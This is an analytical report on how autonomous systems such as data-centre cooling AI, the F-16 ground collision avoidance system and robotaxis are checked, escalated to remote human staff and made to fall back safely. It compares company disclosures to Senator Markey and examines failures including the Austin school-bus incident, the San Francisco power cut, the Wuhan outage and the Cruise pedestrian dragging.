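Whether a robot that has to balance should cut power immediately depends on the situation. If someone's hand is caught in a joint, the robot should stop applying force at once, even if it might fall. If a person is standing beside it, an immediate loss of power could drop the robot on them. ISO has begun a separate standard, 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively. For now, a fence can keep people out of the area where the robot could fall, but this removes much of the reason for building a robot shaped to work among people.

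### Cooling a data centre from the cloud

Buildings and industrial plants usually change far more slowly than robots, so a remote model can control them without constant contact. Google's data-centre cooling is the best-known example. In 2016 Google was using AI from DeepMind, its sister company, to recommend settings to operators. In 2018 the companies announced a system that applied the settings itself:

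1. Every five minutes, a model in the cloud receives readings from thousands of sensors in the cooling plant.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use.
3. The system discards settings about which it has low confidence, and those that break safety limits written by the data centre's operators.
4. It sends the best remaining settings to the data centre.
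5. The local control system checks them against its own limits before applying them.
6. If the AI system fails or an operator switches it off, the local system takes over with conventional rules.

The two checks catch different errors. The cloud check stops the AI from choosing a setting the operators have ruled out. The local check still works if a message arrives corrupted or the cloud's list of limits is out of date. But if the operators set the same limit wrongly in both places, both checks will pass a bad setting.

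The handover is easier than in a car because the local controller was already running the pumps and chillers and only has to resume choosing its own settings. The water and the building also hold enough heat that a missed five-minute update matters little, whereas a car at 30 mph travels about 4 kilometres in that time.

Google and DeepMind reported that energy savings grew from 12% to about 30% over the first nine months as the system gathered data. They had kept the AI within narrow operating limits, giving up some savings for reliability. These are the companies' own figures, and they measure efficiency rather than how often the checks prevented harm.

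In 2025, the Japanese control-system maker Yokogawa and the oil company Saudi Aramco reported that several AI agents were controlling part of the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The agents were trained by reinforcement learning and work with the plant's existing control system. They manage the removal of acidic gases from natural gas, a more dangerous process than the one in the earlier case. The companies reported using 10–15% less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases, and about 5% less electricity.

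Gas plants normally also have a safety instrumented system, with its own sensors and valves, which shuts equipment down if a pressure or temperature passes a limit. Like a robot's safety controller, it reacts to the state of the plant, regardless of who or what chose the settings. An AI agent can still do expensive damage within those limits, for example by wearing out a pump, so operators need to be able to take back control well before a shutdown.

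### When the pilot can't act

The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, the main example in ASTM's aviation standard, has a long service record. It continually predicts where the aircraft would go if it rolled upright and pulled up at about 5 g, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. When the escape path is about to touch the ground, the system flies the manoeuvre. The pilot can override the system, whereas in most robot designs the checker overrides the controller.

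The designers ranked their aims as doing no harm, not impeding the pilot, and avoiding collisions, in that order. It makes sense to put collision avoidance last because fighter pilots fly low on purpose and would probably switch off a system that interfered with normal flying.

The US Air Force and NASA tested the system in flight before the Air Force began fielding it in 2014. In 2016 it recovered the aircraft of a student pilot who had lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona. By 2019 the Air Force credited it with saving eight pilots in seven incidents, and later counts are higher.

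Those rescues are stronger evidence than a simulation, because real pilots were seconds from hitting the ground. But a count of rescues doesn't show how often the system fails or pulls up needlessly, and it is little evidence of how the system handles obstacles that aren't on the map. The system also avoids the hardest part of a car's problem, which is dealing with things that move, because the ground is stationary.

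An AI version of the same idea exists mainly in research. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann, adds a second neural network to the runway-taxiing design described earlier. One network has a small bias on one side of the centreline, while the other does better there but makes large errors further out on the opposite side. The monitor first tries to switch to the network that suits the aircraft's position, and uses the verified fallback only if neither is good enough. The switch can be gradual to avoid a jolt, and rules prevent repeated switching.

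This could keep the aircraft moving more often than an immediate fallback would. But both networks depend on camera images, so they could fail together. He and Schumann tested the networks in a flight simulator, so there is no service record to compare with the F-16's.

### The cases compared

"None cited" in the last column means that the company's descriptions discussed above mention no outside test of the check.

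| Case | Command | Check | Who can override | Fallback | Outside testing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo | Trajectory | Separate AI-based validation layer | Validation layer; remote staff only advise | Not described in its two posts | None cited |
| Zoox | Trajectory | Collision checker with its own perception | Checker; remote staff only advise | Intervention; a patent describes a slower trajectory | None cited |
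| BMW Personal Pilot L3 | Trajectory | Limits from three single-sensor channels | Two channels together; the driver | Fallback trajectory or driver takeover | Regulatory approval of the whole system |
| Mobileye | Trajectory | Guardian | Guardian | Trajectory from a second driving system | None cited |
| Mercedes-Benz CLA with NVIDIA software | Output of an end-to-end model | Parallel classical stack | Safety functions; the driver | Emergency braking; the driver | TÜV Rheinland assessment; Euro NCAP tests of the whole car |
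| Factory robot arm | Joint movements | Safety-rated speed, force and distance limits | Safety controller; anyone who presses the stop button | Stop, with brakes holding the joints | Often independent assessment of the safety functions, not of the AI |
| Humanoid | Joint movements | Similar limits, but stopping is unsettled | Safety controller or a person | Sit or kneel if balance still works; otherwise it may fall | Dedicated ISO standard in development |
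| Google cooling | Plant settings every five minutes | Limits in the cloud and again on site | Local controller; operators | Conventional local rules | None cited |
| Fadhili gas plant | Process settings | Existing control system; such plants normally have a separate shutdown system | Operators; shutdown system | Conventional control or shutdown | None cited |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | The pilot's control inputs | Predicted escape path against a terrain map | The system overrides the pilot, who can override it in turn | Automatic roll and pull-up | Air Force and NASA flight tests; in service since 2014 |

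## What robotaxi and trucking companies disclose about remote assistance

Waymo and Zoox say their remote staff only advise the car. Much of the public detail behind that claim comes from an inquiry by US Senator Edward Markey. On 3 February 2026 he sent 14 questions to Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, and to six developers of self-driving passenger vehicles: May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All seven had replied by the end of March.

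*Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) states that remote staff give the truck information or advice, and that the truck acts on it only if it can find a safe way to do so. Five of the other companies say much the same, while Tesla lets its staff do more. The letters are good evidence of what each company permits, but weaker evidence of how well the arrangements work, because the companies chose what to include in letters that Markey might publish.

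### One request at Waymo

In its letter to Markey, Waymo explains what prompts exchanges like the one about the oddly placed traffic cones. The car sends a request when more context might help it with an ambiguous scene, and it may do so even if it could confidently proceed. Nobody monitors the car between requests to decide whether to step in.

Waymo's system assigns each remote assistance request to an available agent certified for that type of task. Simple tasks include checking whether the cabin is clean or occupied, and harder ones include suggesting a path around an obstacle. A senior group in the US, the Event Response Team, deals with collisions, police and towing.

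A car gets an answer from a remote agent in "a matter of seconds" on average, including the time for messages to travel both ways and for the agent to look and reply. The car keeps making its own decisions while it waits, and Waymo says its cars resolve the "vast majority" of requests before an agent answers.

If advice arrives, the car checks it against the current scene. In one Waymo example, the car held back from a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. Once the road was clear, the car backed up to make room, the agent proposed rejoining the road, and the car did so. The agent then returned to a pool to wait for a request from any vehicle in the fleet.

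For some questions, however, the car waits for the answer. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), in a filing about the San Francisco power cut, that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask an agent to confirm that they may cross. The car then stays where it is until an agent deals with the request. This doesn't contradict the letter to Markey, since dark traffic lights are only one kind of scene, but someone who read only the letter might not expect it.

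### Powers, delays and fallbacks

The latency figures below come from the letters and from answers to follow-up questions from Senator Edward J. Markey's office. They cover only the time a message takes to travel.

| Company | What remote staff may do | Usual one-way latency | Worst case | What the vehicle does without an answer or connection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Not given | Not given | Carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway |
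| May Mobility | Suggest driving choices, or approve those the vehicle proposes | 100–140 ms | 500 ms | Not stated |
| Motional | Approve the vehicle's plan, suggest another path, or tell it to move or stop | 300 ms to staff, 80 ms back | Not given | Moves to or stays in a safe position; field staff may come |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 ms | Not given | Comes to a safe state if it loses the connection completely |
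| Tesla | Advise, change the vehicle's path, nudge it forwards or backwards, or drive it at low speed | Not given | Not given | Not stated |
| Waymo | Advise and suggest paths; a 2 mph tool exists but was unused by February 2026 | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad | Not given | Waits or carries on, depending on the scene; looks for a place to pull over if the connection is unstable |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | Not given | 333 ms | Can pull over by itself |

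These numbers are hard to compare. Waymo's are medians, so half of its messages take longer, possibly much longer. Markey's office calls them averages and doesn't define "worst case" for May Mobility or Zoox. The term could mean the longest delay recorded or a delay that one message in a hundred exceeds.

Motional's usual one-way latency of 300 ms appears to be the highest, but replies travel back much faster, so its round trip takes about 380 ms. If Waymo's and Nuro's messages take equally long in both directions, Waymo's round trip takes about 300 ms for US staff and 500 ms for staff abroad, and Nuro's takes about 400 ms.

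Markey asked how long it takes from a vehicle's request until a person begins to deal with it, and from that person's input until the vehicle acts. None of the companies gave numbers for this whole delay, though Waymo's "matter of seconds" comes closest. The data evidently exist, since Motional evaluates its staff partly on how long they take to connect to a request and resolve it, and Waymo measures its agents' handling time and correctness. Publishing correctness rates, especially for difficult scenes, would help fill the gap left by simulator studies of remote operators.

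### When staff can move the vehicle themselves

Tesla's staff can drive its robotaxis remotely, though the company calls this a last resort. A remote operator can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, although Tesla says elsewhere in its letter that the car must be stationary. Once the operator has control, the system limits the car's speed to 10 mph. The system also limits acceleration and checks the connection and the vehicle's condition. Tesla says remote driving lets it move a car out of a bad position without waiting for an employee or a first responder to reach it.

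Tesla gave no figure for its latency, although it has the most reason of the seven companies to publish one, because its staff may steer directly. At 10 mph, a car travels 1.3 metres during a 300 ms round trip, which matters in a gap between a parked car and a lorry.

Tesla has since reported five robotaxi collisions that happened after a remote operator took control, according to UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*, which relays an analysis by the news site Electrek. The four with published speeds happened at 0.4 to 9 mph, all below the cap. Without a count of remote takeovers, nobody outside Tesla can calculate how often they lead to collisions.

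Two of the five crashes, in July 2025 and January 2026, happened before Tesla wrote to Markey. Markey had asked for every crash in which remote assistance played a part, but Tesla's letter omits that question. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes both crashes, using reports that Tesla had asked regulators to redact.

Waymo has a much narrower tool. If a car stops next to the shoulder of a high-speed road, a specially trained member of the Event Response Team can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle, until it is out of the lane. At that speed, the car takes about 22 seconds to cover 20 metres. Waymo told Markey in February that nobody had used the tool outside training.

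Waymo says that it has never used remote driving. Its tool for moving a stopped car is a small exception to the idea that staff only provide information, because a person prompts the movement. But the agent chooses one slow movement at a fixed angle and doesn't have to correct the steering through delayed video. The tool is closer to the European rule that lets remote staff ask a stopped vehicle to move at up to 6 km/h than to Tesla's remote driving at 10 mph.

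### Does latency matter if the vehicle drives itself?

Markey's office warns that a vehicle in sudden danger needs up-to-date guidance and that "every second — or millisecond — counts". The companies reply that their vehicles don't wait for a person in an emergency. Waymo says remote requests aren't meant for real-time collision avoidance, which the car handles by itself.

The companies have the better argument about latency. A network round trip to Waymo's staff abroad takes about 0.2 seconds longer than one to its US staff, a small difference compared with the seconds staff take to answer. The 300 ms figure that Markey's office cites is for remote driving rather than remote assistance.

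The two sides also disagree about distance. Waymo argues that the network route affects latency far more than distance does, and points out that its US centres have the same latency although they are more than 1,000 miles apart. Markey's office answers that latency from abroad is two-thirds higher. Both comparisons are correct, but saving a tenth of a second each way is a poor reason to prefer the site with lower latency if its agents answer less accurately.

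Advice that is several seconds old is a more serious problem. An agent may approve a route past a fire engine just before a firefighter lays a hose across it. Zoox says that its robotaxi would not act on advice that conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk, even if the agent had seen outdated images. This protects against changes the car can detect and interpret. The car will probably wait for the firefighter, but it may not recognise the hose.

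One remedy is to let answers expire. May Mobility says its system blocks expired commands, but doesn't say how long a command stays valid. None of the other six letters describes such a rule. Unlike a check against the car's own sensors, an expiry time works even when the car has failed to notice that the scene has changed.

### Can a vehicle recognise bad advice?

All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. This assurance is strongest when the car has detected the hazard itself, as it did with the cyclist in Waymo's example. The car then checks a person's suggestion as strictly as its own plan, so a wrong or outdated suggestion could do little harm.

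A car is less able to check a remote agent's answer when it couldn't resolve the question itself. If it can't interpret the cones and requests help to determine whether a lane is closed, it may have no independent way to detect that "open" is wrong. Markey's office supports this concern with the school-bus case, in which a Waymo car relied on an agent's incorrect answer. The office also asks whether high latency had given the agent an outdated view, but offers no evidence that it had.

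May Mobility says its agents can approve manoeuvres that take the vehicle outside its pre-approved driving behaviour. The vehicle still has to validate each manoeuvre and may adjust, delay or reject it, but a person's approval allows it to do something it would not otherwise have done.

Markey's office is also concerned about who gives the advice. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and need a Philippine driving licence, not a US one. The other six companies use no overseas staff, and all their staff hold US licences except a few Motional employees who can't get one because of a disability. Waymo replies that it trains its overseas agents on local road rules, tests them for each type of request, retrains them every six months and leaves the most complex emergencies to US staff.

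A US licence would show that an agent had once passed a test on US traffic law, including the rules for school buses, but not whether the agent can interpret a blurred camera image. An agent's error rate on each type of request would be more informative than their licence or location, and Waymo could publish separate rates for its US and overseas centres.

### Is a vehicle that stops without help dependent on it?

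Several companies told Markey that their vehicles stop safely if they can't reach remote staff. His office treats this as an admission that the vehicles depend on remote staff, since they stop operating until somebody restores the connection.

In the clearest reply, Aurora's Interiano says that if a remote specialist doesn't respond to a truck's request "for whatever reason", the truck's safety should not be affected. Engineers can test this requirement by blocking every response from the specialists, in simulations and on a closed road, and checking where the truck stops. Motional says its vehicles stop after losing the connection, both as a precaution and so that staff can keep track of the fleet.

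The disagreement is partly about what "dependent" means. A truck that has pulled off the freeway may be safe, but it can't deliver its load until it resolves the problem or somebody helps. It depends on remote staff to finish the trip, though not to avoid a crash. Zoox's service also depends on staff capacity, even if the safety of each car does not. The company says that it monitors how busy its remote staff are, and that it will reduce the number of available robotaxis, bring in more staff or transfer work to another centre if necessary.

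This distinction is less useful where stopping creates a hazard. Markey's office notes that the companies' reassurance depends on the vehicle being able to leave the road without guidance. A car that needs help with a dark traffic light is already at a junction, where waiting may block other traffic, as it did during the San Francisco power cut.

Even occasional requests can add up in such an event. Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power cut. If the cars had asked for confirmation at one signal in ten, they would have sent more than 700 requests. Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in such requests so it can respond sooner. Aurora's requirement would be more informative if it also specified where a vehicle may stop and for how long, because a vehicle can meet a narrow definition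 of safety while blocking other road users.

### Why 70 agents for 3,000 cars reveals so little

Waymo was the only one of the seven companies to give the size of its remote staff. In February 2026 it had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time, including the Event Response Team, for about 3,000 vehicles. That is roughly 43 vehicles per agent, but agents aren't assigned to specific vehicles, and not every vehicle is on the road at once.

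The number of requests that 70 agents answer depends on how long each request takes and how much of the agents' time requests occupy:

answered requests per hour = 70 × share of time spent on requests × 3,600 / seconds per request

Waymo reported more than 400,000 rides and four million miles a week, or about 2,400 rides and 24,000 miles an hour, averaged over day and night. All three rows below are compatible with those figures and with 70 agents. The first two columns are assumptions.

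| Agents' time spent on requests | Time per request | Answered requests per hour | Per ride | Miles between requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 60 s | 420 | 0.2 | 57 |
| 50% | 20 s | 6,300 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| 80% | 10 s | 20,160 | 8.5 | 1.2 |

The highest rate is 48 times the lowest. The lowest leaves agents idle 90% of the time, but it may still be plausible. A company might accept that much idle time to keep waits short during a surge, and some agents may also be dealing with collisions or towing.

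The cars must be sending more requests than agents answer. If the cars resolved 80% of their requests before an agent spent any time on them, the total would be five times the number in the table. But many of the requests agents answer may be about matters that don't affect driving, such as a dirty cabin. The staffing figure therefore can't show whether a fleet needs a person's judgement on every ride or only rarely.

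The rate matters because it determines how often even a rare error reaches the road. Suppose agents answer wrongly once in 1,000 times and the car catches nine in ten of those errors. The lowest rate in the table would then lead to about one uncaught error a day across the fleet, and the highest to about 48.

### What the companies withheld

None of the seven companies told Markey how often its vehicles need help. Waymo and May Mobility called the figure confidential. Aurora said only that it varies, Tesla left the question out of its response, and Nuro said that detailed answers about its operations could create security risks or reveal proprietary information.

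The companies have a reasonable objection to publishing a single total. Waymo's cars may request help even when they could proceed without it, so a high count doesn't prove that they need it. If rankings rewarded the fewest requests, a company could improve its position by having its cars proceed more often when uncertain. May Mobility adds that without standard definitions, comparing companies' numbers would be misleading.

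Both objections are reasons to publish better statistics rather than none. Companies could report separately how many requests their vehicles send, how many a person answers, how many answers change the vehicle's plan, and how many requests come from vehicles that can't otherwise proceed. Markey had already asked for the share of sessions in which a person's input altered the driving plan, which partly addresses the companies' concern.

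Motional published one trend. About 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 involved unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% now. These shares can mislead because they don't show whether the total number of interactions rose or fell. If all other kinds of request had stayed constant, the total would have fallen by almost 90%. If obstacle requests had stayed constant and the others had grown, the total would be 15 times as high. Motional attributes the change to better lane changing and obstacle avoidance, which suggests that obstacle requests did fall.

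California's reports on stopped vehicles partly substitute for the missing rate. CPUC's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* expanded the reports that companies must file. A stoppage is a stop of at least two minutes in which the vehicle can't proceed without outside assistance. Platform Aeronaut's *Reported vehicle IDs*, an independent index of the filings, lists 935 driverless stoppages and 50,433 driverless trips for Zoox in the second quarter of 2026, or one stoppage for every 54 trips.

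That ratio excludes any request that staff resolve in under two minutes or while the car is moving, so it is not Zoox's request rate. A stoppage count can also include stops where help turned out to be unnecessary. Waymo told the CPUC that, without expert review of each case, nobody can be certain that a stopped car needed the help it received. Platform Aeronaut notes that companies may also redact parts of their filings while the CPUC reviews their confidentiality claims.

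Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) covered a CPUC conference on 9 January, where Waymo claimed confidentiality for its figures from the power cut. Three weeks later, Waymo chose to publish them in a filing. In the affected area, 829 vehicles had operated over 11 hours and logged 1,593 stoppage events, some of them due to ordinary traffic. Waymo still claims confidentiality for stoppage data in its routine quarterly reports, so it has published no baseline to compare with the figures for that unusual day.

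Waymo and May Mobility also declined to provide details of incidents involving remote staff, or their internal rules on staffing ratios and lost connections. Motional said it had had no crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reported that Markey responded to the letters by asking the road safety regulator NHTSA to investigate. He is also preparing legislation.

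### What has changed since the letters

Waymo's fleet has grown. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that the company recalled about 3,900 robotaxis in June 2026 and about 4,500 in November. The figure of 70 agents dates from February, so it can't be combined with the November count to give a reliable ratio of robotaxis to agents. Waymo told Markey that requests per mile are falling, so total requests don't grow in proportion to mileage, but it didn't give either the old or the new rate.

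A falling rate could also have more than one cause. In its January filing on the power cut, made before Markey's inquiry, Waymo said it could now mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context, so they ask about dark traffic lights less often. After a change like that, the rate could be lower because the software had become better at resolving the scene or because Waymo had changed the conditions under which the cars ask.

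The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that Waymo stopped operating on US freeways in November after California barred its cars from the state's freeways. Until freeway service resumes, Waymo will have little use for the 2 mph tool on freeways, for which it was mainly designed.

Waymo still used remote staff in the Philippines in August, according to Colorado Politics' *What happens when robotaxis meet motorcades in DC?* (2026). Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, objected that remote staff abroad could see live footage of sensitive places in Washington. Waymo repeated that its cars can refuse unsafe guidance, which addresses the risk of somebody misdirecting a car but not Cummings' concern about what staff can see.

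Markey's inquiry didn't cover Chinese operators. In its letter, Waymo contrasts itself with "other U.S. and Chinese companies" that use remote driving, and links to press articles without naming the companies. A competitor's remark doesn't establish which Chinese fleets use remote driving, how often, or at what speeds. Their staffing ratios, like Waymo's, would be hard to interpret without the number and length of requests.

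## Incidents in which fallback or escalation failed

Investigators' reports and recall filings describe occasions when remote assistance or a vehicle's own fallback failed, whereas the companies' letters to Senator Markey describe how remote assistance should work. The reports and filings cover few incidents, but many give the order of events, which helps to identify what went wrong.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

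The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes, but it doesn't regulate. Its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one Waymo incident.

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then drove past the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went past before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. There was no crash.

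Shepardson writes in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* that the passing cars prompted the question, but the NTSB's account gives only the order of events. If Shepardson is right, the car correctly decided to stop, then became less certain because other drivers broke the law.

The agent was in the United States and the day was clear, so neither Waymo's use of overseas staff nor bad weather explains the mistake. The NTSB has not said what the agent could see, how old the images were or how long the agent took to answer. The prompt's wording may have contributed, because it combines two questions, and "no" could mean either that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals were off.

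### Answers that a vehicle can't check

A vehicle can reject advice that contradicts what it has detected, but it can't use this check on an answer it couldn't determine itself. In Austin, the car had requested help determining whether the signals were active, and the advice it received was dangerous only if they were.

The car may still have had some evidence of its own, since it had stopped for the bus. Suppose its sensors put the chance that the signals were active at 90%. Suppose also that agents wrongly answer "No" for 2% of active signals and correctly answer "No" for 98% of inactive ones. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

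(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 16%

The car would keep waiting if it combined the agent's answer with its own estimate, but would drive on if it replaced its estimate with the answer. It would wait in the first case because a one-in-six chance of illegally passing a loading school bus is far too high. If the car's initial estimate had been 50%, the same answer would have reduced the chance to only 2%. The NTSB has not explained how Waymo's software weighs an agent's answer.

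A second agent who also answered "No" would reduce the 16% to about 0.4%, if the two agents' errors were independent. They might not be, since both could be looking at the same unclear image.

When the car asks about a stopped school bus, it could accept "Yes" immediately but ask for a second opinion after "No". A wrong "No" could lead it to hit a child, while a wrong "Yes" only makes it wait a little longer. Demanding proof of every answer would defeat the purpose of asking, but this check would add few requests because stopped school buses are a small part of city driving.

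Collision avoidance still works after a wrong answer, so the car should brake for a child it can see. It has much less time to react to a child who steps out from behind the bus.

### Why a software update didn't end the problem

Waymo cars had passed stopped school buses before, for a different reason. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA opened an investigation into an incident in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. A Waymo car leaving a side street stopped for a bus, then drove around its front, near children who were getting off.

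Waymo explains a series of similar cases in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars are designed not to hold up priority vehicles, which include school buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. As a result, a car that had correctly stopped for a bus could treat itself as blocking the bus and drive on. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to this behaviour and no collisions. By 17 November it had updated all 3,067 affected cars to prioritise staying stopped for the bus.

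The update was complete eight weeks before the agent gave the wrong answer in Austin. Cars that no longer drive on by themselves might ask agents about school buses more often, which would make the agents' accuracy more important. Neither Waymo nor the NTSB has said whether the cars have asked more often.

In November 2026, NHTSA began a review of 2,895 cars to examine whether the update was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

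Violations after the update show that the problem continued, but the update may still have reduced how often they happened. The faulty behaviour had been widespread for only about nine weeks before the update was complete, and roughly 38 school weeks passed between the update and NHTSA's review. If violations had fallen from four a week to one, there would have been 36 before the update and 38 after it. Waymo's fleet also grew in that time, so its cars had more chances to meet a school bus.

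Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving car safety, asks in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* when a company should stop operating while it works on a known fault. Austin's school district had asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times, and Waymo refused. Koopman suggests that Waymo could instead have put safety drivers in the cars or used bus-tracking apps to avoid the buses.

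The district's request seems reasonable to me, because the danger was limited to known places and a few hours a day. Waymo could have kept most of its service running while it tested the repair. Waymo wrote in its own filing that, before deciding on a recall, it considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January weren't Waymo's, but one bus stop is far too little data to compare rates.

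### Too many questions in San Francisco

During the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025, most of Waymo's difficulty came from the number of requests for confirmation its cars sent. A substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, Fortune reported. At first, Waymo's cars had little trouble with the dark traffic lights. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, told a city hearing that conditions became harder as the power cut continued into the evening, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The cars were reaching more dark junctions and sending more requests.

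The cars still crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But those that sent confirmation requests waited longer as the backlog grew, much as in the earlier queue calculation.

Text messages reported in Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) show what happened that evening. At 4 p.m., Waymo said it was still serving the city. At 5:46 p.m., Mayor Daniel Lurie told Waymo's chief executive that one of the company's cars was blocking a fire engine headed to a fire. Waymo paused the service at 6 p.m., directed its cars to pull over, and brought them back to their depots in waves. The chief executive later told Lurie that the reported locations had been clear before 7 p.m.

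Emergency workers also had trouble reaching Waymo. City dispatchers called its hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller waited 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. In a summary of the hearing, SFCTA, the county's transport authority, says Waymo blamed the hotline delays on the same surge in assistance requests that had stranded the cars. Having staff who answer only the hotline would help prevent these delays.

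### Overloaded staff or a lost connection?

At first, several experts suspected that the cars had lost contact with Waymo. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* reported that the power cut had also knocked out mobile networks. Bryant Walker Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* suggested that the cars couldn't receive help, that they rejected the advice they got, or that Waymo managed the queue badly.

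Waymo attributes the delays to a backlog of requests, which implies that many cars could still contact the remote assistance centre, though some may have lost their connection. More staff could reduce the backlog, but cars that lost their connection would need another way to contact the centre, such as a second mobile network.

Smith, a law professor, also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Answering requests in the order they arrive may then waste time, because a car at the back can't use its answer until the car in front moves. The centre should answer the front car first, even if its request came later.

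Koopman told Fortune that the episode looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He said Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars began having problems, and warned that an earthquake could leave thousands of robotaxis blocking the roads. Missy Cummings wants federal rules requiring backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

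An earlier pause would have made it harder for people to get home, because the city's trains were also running a reduced service. But Waymo could have stopped accepting new trips while its cars finished the ones in progress, which would have reduced new requests to the centre without leaving passengers at the roadside. The length of the queue is a better trigger for such a pause than a text message from the mayor, because the centre can measure it before the streets are blocked.

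Waymo's main fix is to tell its cars when an area has lost power. This reduces the agents' workload but also removes a human check from some crossings. The change is worthwhile if the agents almost always confirmed what the car already planned to do, but Waymo has not published how often they did.

The fix also applies only to power cuts. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026) reports that stalled Waymo cars again added to gridlock during the city's Fourth of July celebrations. Lurie then asked California for statewide standards for robotaxis at major events and in emergencies.

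### Baidu's robotaxis stop in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on roads in Wuhan. Police blamed a "system failure" and said nobody was injured, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*.

In *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, Wang describes how one passenger, Lu Guanggu, called customer service and got no answer after his car stopped on an elevated ring road. After about half an hour, a recorded message in the car gave a "network issue" as the cause. The doors opened, but he stayed inside because of the traffic passing close by. A trip that should have taken 20 minutes lasted nearly two hours. Videos appeared to show that other drivers had run into some of the stopped cars.

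Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the most likely cause was a break in communication between the cars and Baidu's central system. The 凤凰网 column *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) states as fact that the lost connection triggered a fallback that stopped the cars where they were. Baidu has not confirmed this. As of September, it had not disclosed the cause or its repairs, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

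Lu's car left the main carriageway only after its emergency-call system responded. This suggests that the car could still drive and could have stopped somewhere better than a live lane. If a broken connection did cause the stoppage, the fallback relied on the same connection it was meant to do without. A car should be able to choose a stopping place and drive there using only its onboard systems.

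Baidu suspended the Wuhan service the next day. Gioino (2026) reports that the Chinese government suspended new robotaxi permits a few weeks later. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that the government lifted the suspension in July. Apollo Go returned to some outer districts of Wuhan in August. No cause has been published, so nobody outside the company and the investigation can tell whether the same failure could happen again.

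### When pulling over did the harm

Leaving the road would have been safer for the cars in Wuhan, but a robotaxi in San Francisco injured a pedestrian when it tried to do so on 2 October 2023. A car with a human driver had first struck her and thrown her into the path of the robotaxi, which was run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but hit her and stopped with her underneath before it tried to leave the road.

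According to Cruise's November 2023 recall filing, the car's collision-detection software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. The car was programmed to pull over out of traffic after a side impact, so it drove forward and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet, at up to 7 mph. It did this automatically, without needing a remote agent's approval.

The fallback failed because the robotaxi's software misclassified the crash and had stopped tracking the person underneath the car. The software responded as if another car had scraped the robotaxi's door, in which case pulling over would have made sense. Cruise updated 950 cars so that they would stay still after a similar crash. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and the company later closed its robotaxi business.

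On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica struck a nine-year-old girl who had run into the road from behind a parked vehicle. The car braked before hitting her, and NTSB investigators report that it stopped in its lane almost immediately afterwards and stayed there. A remote agent called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. The girl had minor injuries.

Escalation works well in the minutes after a crash, because the car has already stopped and a delay of a few seconds does little harm. The car could stay still until a person confirms that nobody is touching it or underneath it. That person needs a way to see those areas. If the cameras have a blind spot under the car, someone at the scene has to look, and the car should stay where it is until they have, even if it blocks the lane.

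### Responses that came too late or were too weak

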